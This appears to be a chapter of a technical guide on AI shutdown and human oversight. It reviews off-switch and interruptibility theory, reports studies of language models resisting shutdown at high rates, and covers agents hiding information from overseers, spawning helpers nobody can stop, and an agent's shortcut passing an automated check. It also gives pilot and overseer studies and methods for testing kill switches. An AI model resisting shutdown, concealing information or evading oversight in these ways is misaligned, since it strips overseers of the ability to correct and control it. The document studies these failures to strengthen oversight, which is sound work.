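An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent is beneficial, meaning that E(U) ≥ 0. Suppose that in some situation the expected outcome were worse than shutdown. A vigilant human would request shutdown there, and an obedient agent would comply. The outcome would then be the shutdown outcome, which cannot be worse than itself. So the expected outcome is at least as good as shutdown in every situation, and averaging over all situations gives

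E(U) ≥ E(U₀) ≥ 0

where the second step is caution. Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the mail agent first moves every message into a store that only it can read. Stopping it halfway would lose the whole mailbox, so a vigilant employee would let it finish, even if she would have been better off never starting it.

Vigilance requires the most knowledge, because the expected values depend on the agent's actual policy, including what it will do after the human decides. She can be vigilant without knowing anything by always requesting shutdown, but then the agent does no work. Suppose the mail agent saves the employee ten minutes on 19 mailboxes out of 20 and loses her five hours on the other one. If she can't tell them apart, she loses an average of 5.5 minutes per run, so she has to stop every run. If she can recognise the bad one, she stops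 only that run and saves an average of 9.5 minutes per mailbox.

An agent can also produce good outcomes without being under the human's control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user says, and so happens to shut down exactly when it should. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, this chatbot would do worse than one that was switched off. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to doing at least as well as shutdown under every change in the human's values and behaviour that leaves her vigilant.

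The definitions are hard to apply directly, because vigilance and caution depend on what the human truly values. A designer who could calculate those values could train the agent to pursue them, and would have less need of instructions. Two older proposals avoid this problem. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward, so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing a shutdown request. But the agent then plans as if no request will come, and may start helpers that nobody can stop. Causal indifference fixes this by making the agent plan for both possibilities, but it still gives the agent no reason to keep the human properly informed.

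### An agent that knows something the overseer does not

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which an agent can take an action, shut itself down, or wait and let a human decide. The agent and the human receive the same payoff, but only the human knows whether the action is good, so the agent does best by waiting. The game assumes that the human knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption.

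In their main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The agent has code written for the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), and only the agent knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
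|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the agent always waits. On version 1.0, allowing the code would be worth −1 on average, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she allows it. Over both versions, waiting is worth 1 on average.

They can do better if the agent runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. The human then knows that a question means modern code, so she refuses on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The average is

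(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4

This is the only optimal joint policy, and it leaves the human no choice in half the cases. She is perfectly rational and the agent shares her goals, yet she cannot stop legacy code from running on version 2.0, where it does harm. The agent runs the code because the loss on version 2.0 is only 1, while the gain on version 1.0 is 3.

Always waiting is optimal when the human's observations make the agent's redundant. Given what she sees, the agent's observation must then tell her nothing more about the state:

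O(agent) ⊥ S | O(human)

Here O stands for an observation, S for the state (not for shutdown, as above), and ⊥ for "is independent of". The human doesn't have to see everything, as long as she can decide at least as well as the agent could. Conversely, if her observations are redundant, the agent never needs to ask. In the file example, the agent could make its own observation redundant by telling her which kind of code it has. She would then make every decision and allow only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

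Partly informing the human can have the opposite effect. In a second example from Garber and colleagues, there are three versions and two types of code:

| Human's system | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent does best by always waiting. She then allows the code on version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the average payoff is 7/6 when the agent always waits, but 4/3 when it runs type A immediately and waits only on type B. The second digit helps her most when she also knows the type of code, and the agent can convey the type only by waiting on one type and not the other.

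Giving the human more information never lowers the best average payoff, but it may mean that she gets to decide less often. The same can happen when the agent can send a few more messages. A company that wants its employee to have the final decision should therefore show her everything the agent knows that is relevant to it, since adding one more indicator may not be enough.

### When the assumptions fail

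The assumption that the agent and the human share the same payoffs matters most. Suppose the agent was rewarded in training for running programs and not penalized for crashes, so it values running modern code on version 1.0 at 1 instead of −5. Running modern code immediately would then be worth 3 to it on average, and waiting only 2.5. It would never ask, and the human's average payoff would fall from 7/4 to 1/2.

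Questions also take up the human's time. According to Garber and colleagues, Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results of the original game require free feedback. Suppose the agent names the kind of code in each question, and each question reduces the human's payoff by c. Asking every time yields 2 − c, while asking only about modern code yields 7/4 − c/2. Asking every time is better only if c is less than 1/2, so even an agent that can explain everything may have good reason not to ask.

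Human error gives the agent another such reason. If the human knows the kind of code but answers wrongly more than a quarter of the time, both do better when the agent runs legacy code without asking. She may also fail to work out what the agent's question implies. Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores what the agent's choice reveals, and cite experiments suggesting that people often reason this way. Giving such a human more information can lower the average payoff, so even an agent that shares her goals may prefer to show her less.

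The game also ends after a single decision. In a longer task, an agent can use one step to change which interventions are available at the next, as with D₁ in Carey and Everitt's chain.

### Interfering with what the overseer sees

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies when an agent that fully shares the human's goals would restrict what she sees. An action interferes with her observations if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given her more information.

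An agent with no private information never needs to do this. In one example, an agent installs software on a machine where logging is off. In the best joint policy, it turns on logging first so the human will see whether the installation failed.

When the agent has private information, its best policy can be to hide some of what the human would otherwise see. Suppose the human sees a list of ten versions of a program, and only the agent knows which of them are compatible with the human's other software. If the agent can only hide entries, it does best by hiding the incompatible ones. Each act of hiding removes information when taken alone, but a human who knows the agent's policy learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, because everything left on it must be compatible. The agent wouldn't need to hide anything if it could tell her which versions are compatible, though Emmons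 and colleagues add that messages take time and people may misunderstand them.

An agent can also interfere to learn what the human wants. For example, an agent that schedules computing jobs might show her a false choice between two kinds of machine, because her answer will help it choose for her later. It no longer has this reason to interfere if she can state her preference.

Human error provides another reason. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a user must choose between two settings. One is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so its expected value is 4. The model of the user makes mistakes more likely when the difference is small:

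P(better setting) = e^d / (1 + e^d)

Here d is the difference in expected value. With the summary, d is always 4 and the user gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, d is 1 half the time and 7 the other half, and the user gets 3.86 on average. A helpful agent would therefore show the summary, although another model of human error could favour the manual.

If the human knows the agent's policy, interference makes her less certain but does not make her probabilities wrong. However, she seldom knows a learned agent's policy. Suppose the mail agent leaves obvious newsletters off the list it shows for approval, so the employee can concentrate on doubtful messages. If she thinks the list is complete, she will be wrong about what she is approving, and she can't remove a message she doesn't see. The harness should therefore create the list from the deletion job, rather than letting the agent write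 it.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies whether an agent and its overseer can learn over many steps when the agent should ask. At each step, an already trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses "play" or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses "trust" or "oversee".

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
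| Agent plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The action goes ahead | The human can replace the action or shut the agent down |

Overseeing has no effect unless the agent asks, much like clicking a "pause" button when the harness registers the click but does nothing. Overman and Bayati deliberately left out a human override to isolate the agent's incentives to ask.

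Their main theorem concerns games in which each side's expected total reward has a shared part Φ:

agent's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's policy

human's value = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's policy

Suppose the agent switches from "ask" to "play" in some state and does at least as well as before. The human's policy has not changed, so Φ cannot have fallen. The human then also does at least as well, provided that her other term doesn't fall when the agent asks less. Overman and Bayati call this condition the ask-burden assumption.

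One way to satisfy both requirements is to give both sides the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and smaller ones for asking and overseeing. The theorem is then true by definition, because both values are the same. Its usefulness depends on the large penalty, which doesn't apply to an unsafe action the designer forgot to list. In one test, the large penalty is 50 and the smaller ones are 0.1 each. If we ignore later steps, oversight is worthwhile when its chance of preventing a violation is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

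Overman and Bayati's main test used 144 invented tasks with tools such as email and smart locks, and held back 30 of the tasks from training. Language models with about 30 billion parameters played both the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones, on average over ten runs. The model playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky states and 2.7% of safe ones.

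Overman and Bayati acknowledge that tests with real overseers still need to be done. The agent has to ask while the overseer is paying attention, so an overseer who attended to 90% of risky states, independently of when the agent asks, could intervene in only about 89%. A harness that holds the action until she answers would help more than improving her timing, because she would no longer have to guess when the agent will ask. The designers also decided which states were risky when they built the tasks, so the test does not show that an agent would recognise a danger they had missed.

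### Agents that learn from being stopped

If an agent is still learning, interventions can teach it to avoid its overseer. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so going outside earns it 0.5 on average, and it may learn to stay indoors even though its designers wanted the boxes brought in.

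"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if it learns in the long run to act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have interrupted it before. Such an agent does not learn to avoid interruptions or to seek them.

They show with a small example how an agent that takes interruptions into account can go wrong. In one state, the agent earns 0.9 per step if it stays, and nobody can interrupt it. It can also earn 1 by moving to a second state and 1 for each step it stays there, but an interruption in that state reduces the step's reward to 0. Each reward counts half as much as one a step earlier. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second state succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays in the first state, where nobody can interrupt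 it.

Whether an agent learns this depends on its learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that estimate the long-run value of each action in each state. After an action that earns reward r and leads to a new state, they move their estimate towards these targets:

Q-learning: r + γ × (value of the best action in the new state)

Sarsa: r + γ × (value of the action the agent actually takes in the new state)

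If an overseer forces the agent to take a poor action in the new state, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led there, while Q-learning still uses the estimated value of the best action available. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple change to the algorithm makes it so.

The conditions include a finite number of states and enough exploration to try every action in every state repeatedly. A stop that always worked could prevent this exploration, so some interruptions must fail during learning, though less often over time. In one schedule that meets the conditions, the chance of failure at step t is 1/ln t, which is still 7% after a million steps. Replacing the 1 with a smaller constant lowers this chance but slows exploration. A company could accept such failures in a simulator,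 but not on a real mailbox. The proof covers only agents that keep a table of values for every state and action, so it does not apply to language models.

In another approach, described in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs, so that the agents gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In simple grid games, these agents did nearly as well as possible given the length of each run. But when an agent can press a button to extend the game, it chooses at random between a short and a long game, even if it could collect far more in the long one. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful, because a longer run is often better for the human too.

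### Do language models accept shutdown?

Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome of continuing to run will reliably try to prevent its shutdown. Thorstad replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request to stop is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that cares about human preferences would take it into account. The off-switch game relies on the same idea. Thorstad concedes that an agent with little concern for those preferences might still resist shutdown, but says this needs a separate argument.

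Measured rates of shutdown resistance vary widely with the model and its instructions. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen leading models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time without an instruction to allow it. With such an instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% with a clearer instruction and to 2% with one that gave shutdown priority over everything else. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that resistance disappeared in three leading models after further clarification.

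Schlatter and colleagues conclude that some leading systems can resist in some situations, and that this resistance can be hard to eliminate. Thorstad agrees that some current models sometimes resist, but doubts that this predicts what future agents would do when a catastrophe was at stake. He points out that the evidence comes from a single study of a single task, that the models did no significant harm by continuing, and that one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the remaining resistance. He thinks the models may simply have been finishing their assigned task.

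An overseer can decide how far to rely on a request without settling the dispute over whether the model meant to resist or misunderstood, because the work continued either way. The same request failed about nine times in ten or almost never, depending on the instructions that came with it, so she should test the exact instructions and wording she will use. The three models date from 2025 and have successors, so these rates are poor estimates for a current agent.

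Even at a 2% failure rate, a company that makes 200 stop requests a year should expect about four to fail. For the mail agent, "end" is still the better choice, because the harness carries it out whether or not the trained model would comply. This advantage lasts only while the agent cannot change the harness or start copies of itself outside it. An agent that can run code should therefore not have write access to the harness or its credentials.

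## Measuring what human overseers know

A correct model of the mail agent helps the employee only if she has it in mind when she needs it. An engineer can prove that the harness accepts "end" in every state while the agent runs, but the proof doesn't show that the employee knows what "end" does or would think of it while a folder of contracts is disappearing. Only tests on people can show that, and researchers have run such tests on airline pilots since the early 1990s. Studies of people who supervise learned agents are newer, and most of them don't measure whether the supervisors know their options and think of them when needed.

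### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks reliably:

1. Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including which risks are imminent and what would avert them.
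3. Self-control: the person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Causal power excludes "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button. An intervention that passes the four tests of availability gives the overseer causal power in this sense. Epistemic access includes knowing which means of influence exist and what each would do. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about interface design, describes this condition the same way.

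Sterz and colleagues require the overseer to know only enough to achieve her goal. They define the conditions but offer no way to measure them. A test should show which condition failed, because each failure needs a different remedy. If the employee lets the agent delete her contracts, she may have had no working control, not known about the one she had, been looking elsewhere, or not cared. More training on the controls would help only if she didn't know about them.

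### A simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco

Sarter and Woods (1993) made the most direct measurements of what overseers know about interventions, in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA. They tested 20 airline pilots on the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, which can fly a programmed route by itself and has many modes. Fourteen had flown this aircraft for their airline and averaged 1,011 hours in computerised cockpits. The other six were about to finish training on the aircraft.

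Each pilot flew a training simulator from Los Angeles to San Francisco for about an hour. An instructor played both the co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did. Sarter and Woods designed the flight around difficulties that pilots tended to have, which they knew from a survey and from watching training sessions. The flight included changed instructions from air traffic control and a failing radio signal. In quiet phases, they also asked the pilot about events that there wasn't time to simulate. They didn't stop the flight to do this, so the pilots had to apply their knowledge to the situation they were in.

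Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. But more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, most of which involved unusual situations or predicting what the system would do.

One of these was aborting a takeoff at 40 knots. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots left out this step when they described what they would do. When the experimenters asked about it directly, three of the 16 realised their mistake. Two others were unsure and said they would hold the throttles back by hand. Four pilots disconnected the autothrottle immediately, but one of them didn't know why this was necessary. Most of the pilots had therefore misjudged the effect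 of pulling back the throttles, an intervention that takes effect at first but that the system then reverses.

Another task concerned approach mode, in which the autopilot follows radio beams down to the runway. The experimenters asked how to leave this mode if air traffic control ordered a change of heading and altitude to avoid other traffic. Three methods would work at that point:

| What the pilot knew | Pilots |
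|---|---|
| All three methods | 3 |
| Two of the three | 3 |
| At least one method that works, but also suggested one that doesn't | 7 |
| No method | 7 |

Seven pilots therefore didn't know of any available intervention, and another seven thought they had at least one that was not available. Six pilots thought they could leave the mode by pressing the approach button again. (In their discussion, Sarter and Woods say that 14 pilots suggested something ineffective, which fits the table only if the 14 include the seven who knew no method.) A pilot on a collision course would have no time to discover that the first attempt had failed.

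The pilots also had trouble predicting mode changes. Five named both of the main indications that appear during the takeoff roll, 12 named one, and three named neither. Go-around mode, which a pilot uses to abandon a landing, becomes available below 2,000 feet. Five pilots knew this altitude, eight knew only that availability depended on altitude, four did not know what it depended on, and three gave the wrong condition.

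During the descent, the experimenters switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft vertically, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at the display. An employee might be just as slow to realize that the mail agent had not shown an expected notice.

Experience made a major difference on only three tasks. For example, none of the six trainees knew what the system does if the pilot selects an excessive rate of climb, while nine of the 14 experienced pilots did. Trainees also forgot nine times to activate a mode after entering new targets, while the larger group of experienced pilots forgot twice. But experience gave no comparable advantage in aborting the takeoff or leaving approach mode. Airline pilots rarely need to do either, so they seldom discover on ordinary flights that they don't know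 how.

In a real aborted takeoff, a pilot who forgot the autothrottle might notice the throttles moving and react. Sarter and Woods doubt that pilots who didn't understand the system would anticipate the need to hold the throttles back. The study cannot settle this, because the aborted takeoff was only described.

### A wrong mode that nobody mentioned

Asking pilots about a mode draws their attention to it. Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, instead tested whether pilots would notice a wrong mode without being prompted. They modelled the test on the January 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, in which the crew may have selected the wrong descent mode. On the original control panel, "-32" could mean a descent at an angle of 3.2 degrees or a much steeper descent at 3,200 feet per minute.

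Twelve airline pilots were told only that they were helping to test a new display for landings in poor visibility. They called out their settings to an experimenter, who entered them. On the fourth approach, the experimenter selected the steep descent instead of the angle the pilot had asked for.

| What the pilot did | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Noticed immediately and had the mode corrected | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
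| Took manual control about 500 feet above the ground, too late to avoid a crash | 6 |
| Did not act before the aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

Ten of the 12 pilots missed the problem until the aircraft was far below its intended path. (One passage of the report puts seven pilots in the third row, but that would make the total 13.) Only the first pilot recognised the wrong mode. The descent worried all 12, and some asked for speed brakes or a shallower angle without noticing that the autopilot was not following an angle.

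Manual control works in both modes, so the pilots could have saved the aircraft without knowing which mode it was in. But they still had to recognise in time that they should take manual control.

The pilots had never flown an A320 or used a head-up display, which projects flight data in front of the windscreen. The display they used did not show the mode. The sample was also small. If we treat the 12 pilots as a random sample, ten failures are compatible with a true failure rate between 52% and 98%.

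### Predicting what a learned agent will do

The pilots supervised systems that engineers had designed and documented. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people understand an agent that learned its behaviour by trial and reward. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects. At 14 points in the game, 124 people without AI training predicted its choice and then saw what it did.

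One group saw only the game. A second group also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the agent's calculations. A third group saw bars showing how many points of each kind the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. Afterwards, everyone described how the agent made its decisions.

People who had seen both kinds of explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who had seen neither. The bars also helped eight people notice a flaw in the agent's estimates. The agent predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked an enemy, because it had learned with Sarsa while sometimes choosing targets at random.

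Better descriptions did not lead to consistently better predictions, and no group improved over the course of the game. When the agent made a counter-intuitive choice, no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with none made the best. Some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account, when a simple rule such as "attack the weakest enemy" would have given the right answer. The group with both explanations also ran out of time more often than the other three groups combined.

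*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) found that saliency maps and plain screenshots were equally helpful for predicting what a learned Pac-Man agent would do. A company should therefore not assume that an employee who can explain the mail agent well, or has studied explanations of it, can predict what it will do.

Neither experiment included questions about interventions, and the people in Anderson and colleagues' study could not stop the agent. An employee might predict exactly which messages the mail agent will delete and still not know whether "pause" works.

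### Approvals and interruptions

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* summarises a more recent study by Anthropic of how people supervise language-model agents, based on millions of interactions, many of them with its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something seems unusual.

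The figures don't establish that users learned when to step in, though they may well have. Users who approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent instead. Interruptions could therefore become more common even if users had learned nothing about the agent. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's post, adds that Claude Code required approval of every action by default at the time, so part of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

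The figures also don't include how many turns needed an interruption or how many interruptions came in time, so a user who interrupts nine turns in 100 could be catching every serious error or none.

Researchers can test what overseers know by planting an error and checking whether they catch it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks and were at one point asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

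Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, users approve 97% of such requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the 97% alone doesn't show that users are careless. The planted command is better evidence because everyone who approved it made a mistake.

Anthropic published the study to support making the automated check the default. The testers had none of their own work at stake and might have been more careful with their own files. Still, the request itself gave every tester the option to refuse the command. Most of them therefore failed to pay attention or to recognise the danger, and telling them about more controls would probably not have helped.

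### What supervising scientists could see and steer

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code could do ordinary laboratory tasks. The scientists set a task, let the agent run, and then examined its output and records, rather than watching it continuously.

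In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It used one fly to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the result passed the automatic check. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

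In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground. The lead researcher could quickly check the underlying data on a plot, because a walking fly's left and right legs alternate and their curves should rise and fall in opposite phase. But the plot can look right even if every label is off by one video frame, which can happen when data pass between a programming language that counts from zero and another that starts at one. An overseer should therefore know which errors a display cannot show.

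The scientists steered the agents mainly through the instructions they wrote before a run. Short instructions left the agent to choose much of the method itself, but the scientists worried that detailed ones gave it the solution. They often learned what the agent had done only after it finished.

Passi and Singh argue that timely intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control, and that the developers of the agents they observed tend to neglect the first two. A complete log may not solve the problem. In one example they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The fieldwork shows how supervision can fail, but it covers too few cases to show how often.

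### Which conditions the studies measure

| Study | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarter and Woods | Simulator with working controls | Tested, including which interventions work and what they do | Partly tested, through the lost signal |
| Johnson and Pritchett | Pilots could take manual control | Tested only for the current mode | Tested together with knowledge |
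| Anderson and colleagues | None | Tested only for the agent's next action | Not tested |
| *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* | Users could refuse or interrupt | Not tested | Not tested |
| Anthropic's planted command | Testers could refuse | Tested only for recognising danger | Tested together with knowledge |
| Passi and Singh | Described, mostly before a run | Described | Described |

None of these studies measured fitting intentions. Most also assumed causal power, because the researchers supplied the controls. A company cannot make that assumption, since Khan's tests of agent frameworks showed that a control can report success while an action goes ahead. Only Sarter and Woods systematically tested knowledge of interventions, so their study is the best model for a test of overseers.

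### A test for overseers

Before testing the employee, an engineer needs an answer key. She tries every intervention in every state on a copy of the mail agent with a test mailbox. She then works out, for each moment in the test, what someone who has seen only the trace could know. (The smallest sufficient model shows which states the employee has to tell apart.) The right answer about an intervention may be "yes", "no" or "I can't tell". These are some questions for the original mail agent with the added "end" command:

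| Moment | Question | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screen has shown "working" for eight seconds | Would "pause" stop the deletions? | I can't tell | Yes |
| The agent is paused | What would "resume" do? | Continue with the old list | Start again from the beginning |
| The tester says that the job has gone out | What would "end" do? | End the agent, but not the deletions | Stop the deletions |
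| The tester says that the job has gone out, and a backup exists | Could you still get the messages back? | Yes, from the backup | No |

The tester should begin with an open question, such as "What could you do now to save these messages?", because nobody will remind the employee of her options in an emergency. Three of the pilots remembered the autothrottle only when someone mentioned it. The tester can then go through a list of interventions, including some that don't work. For each one, the employee says whether it would work, what it would do, how long it would remain available and how she would know it had succeeded. She should also give her reasons, because one pilot gave the right answer about the autothrottle without understanding it.

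The tester should question the employee while she is using the agent, in quiet moments and before she sees what happens next. The test should concentrate on rare situations, since people can do well on routine tasks without knowing how to intervene. It should also include unannounced problems, some early and some after dozens of harmless requests. The tester should ask about a problem only after the employee has had a chance to react, because asking sooner would alert her to it. She should agree beforehand to a test that may contain surprises.

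**How to score the answers.** Each of the three errors needs its own rate:

false belief = (refused or ineffective interventions she expects to work) / (refused or ineffective interventions tested)

missed intervention = (available interventions she overlooks or rejects) / (available interventions tested)

wrong effect = (accepted interventions whose effect she predicts wrongly) / (accepted interventions tested)

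An intervention is "ineffective" here if the system accepts it but nothing happens. If it does something other than what the overseer expects, her mistake counts only as a wrong effect. In the approach-mode task, three methods worked, and the pilots suggested four kinds that didn't. A pilot who named two of the three and believed in one of the four would have a missed-intervention rate of 33% and a false-belief rate of 25%. A pilot who said every method worked would miss nothing but have a false-belief rate of 100%, so neither rate is enough alone.

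When the right answer is "I can't tell", the tester should record a "yes" or "no" in a separate category for unjustified certainty, even if the answer turns out to be correct. Training can teach an overseer to avoid this mistake, even though it cannot teach her whether "pause" will work.

For the unannounced problems, the tester records whether the overseer's action took effect before the deadline. If the overseer fails to act but answers the questions correctly afterwards, she has the knowledge but didn't use it. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge. The remedy is practice or a better alarm. If her answers are also wrong, she needs to learn how the controls work.

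The company should not combine the results into a single score, because an employee could answer 18 of 20 questions correctly and miss only the two about interventions that could save her contracts. It should also be cautious about results from a small group. If 20 employees all pass, the failure rate among similar employees could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Why confidence is a poor substitute

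Asking overseers how well they know the system would be much quicker, but they may overestimate their knowledge. Sarter and Woods found signs of this among pilots, whose problems in the simulator were more numerous and more serious than earlier surveys had suggested. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The comparison is rough because the surveys involved different pilots, and Sarter and Woods present it only as an indication.

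They suggest several reasons for this overconfidence. Pilots can rely on a few familiar methods and avoid the parts of the system they don't understand. The situations that would expose their mistakes are rare, and the displays may not show that anything is wrong. Similarly, an employee who always lets the mail agent finish will never discover that "pause" stops working.

Doubt isn't a reliable guide to what overseers know either. The steep descent worried all of Johnson and Pritchett's pilots, but four never acted. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in a drone supervision experiment that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one. How knowledgeable people feel may partly reflect how much influence they have, so it cannot replace a test of what they know.

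Confidence is still worth recording next to each answer, because it shows where mistakes are most dangerous. The tester can compare it with the results:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

If the employee says she is 95% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right, she is overconfident by 35 percentage points. Her trainer should start with the four wrong answers, because she is unlikely to check them before relying on them.

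## Rehearsing interventions and learning from incidents

An employee can answer every question about the mail agent correctly and still fail to stop it, because the engineer worked out the answers on a copy and the real agent may have changed since. In a rehearsal, the people who would be on duty carry out an intervention on the real, running system, and someone records whether it had the intended effect and how long it took.

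### What to rehearse

The company should rehearse each intervention it lists as available, in every state where it relies on that intervention. For "end", those states are working, paused and submitted. Rehearsals should also cover situations that the transition system doesn't treat as separate states, such as a run that has started a helper agent or one that has lasted for hours.

To confirm that an intervention worked, overseers should check whatever it was meant to protect. The engineer can count the messages on the mail server when the employee clicks and again four minutes later, which is enough time for a three-minute deletion job to finish. Seeing "stopped" on a screen isn't enough, because in Khan's tests some effects occurred after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

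The engineer should time the whole response as well as the command. Suppose the harness holds deletion jobs for two minutes. An alert appears after 15 seconds, the employee notices it 50 seconds later, takes 40 seconds to read the list and decide, and needs five to click "cancel". That takes 110 seconds in total, so she cancels the job with ten seconds to spare. A colleague who needs a minute to read the list and decide would be too late, even though the button works.

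A rehearsal should continue until the agent is running normally again. Herrmann noted that people avoid emergency stops because restarting is slow and costly, and an overseer who has restarted the agent before knows how slow and costly that is.

Suppliers' promises also need testing. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports the company's claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. A customer should test all four levels, because success at one is little evidence that the others work.

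### How many successes are enough

If an intervention fails with probability p each time, n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, the second line gives 2,994.2, so 2,995 independent trials without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%.

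| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all successful |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the engineer allows for one failure in the series, she must plan about 4,740 trials to support the same 0.1% bound. If she repairs the fault instead, she has a new version and must start counting again.

With a script in place of the trained model and ten seconds per run, 2,995 trials take a little over eight hours. With the real agent and ten-minute runs, they take almost three weeks. Drills with people cannot be repeated that many times. After a year of monthly drills, all successful, a company can rule out only failure rates above 22%. Automatic trials should therefore be used to measure how reliable the command is, and drills to check whether people notice the problem, know whom to call and act in time.

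The 0.1% figure also applies only to the mix of situations in the trials. If the engineer divides 2,995 trials equally among three states, the roughly 998 trials in each state rule out a failure rate of 0.3% or higher for that state. If only 30 of the trials involve a helper agent, "end" could still fail in up to 9.5% of such runs.

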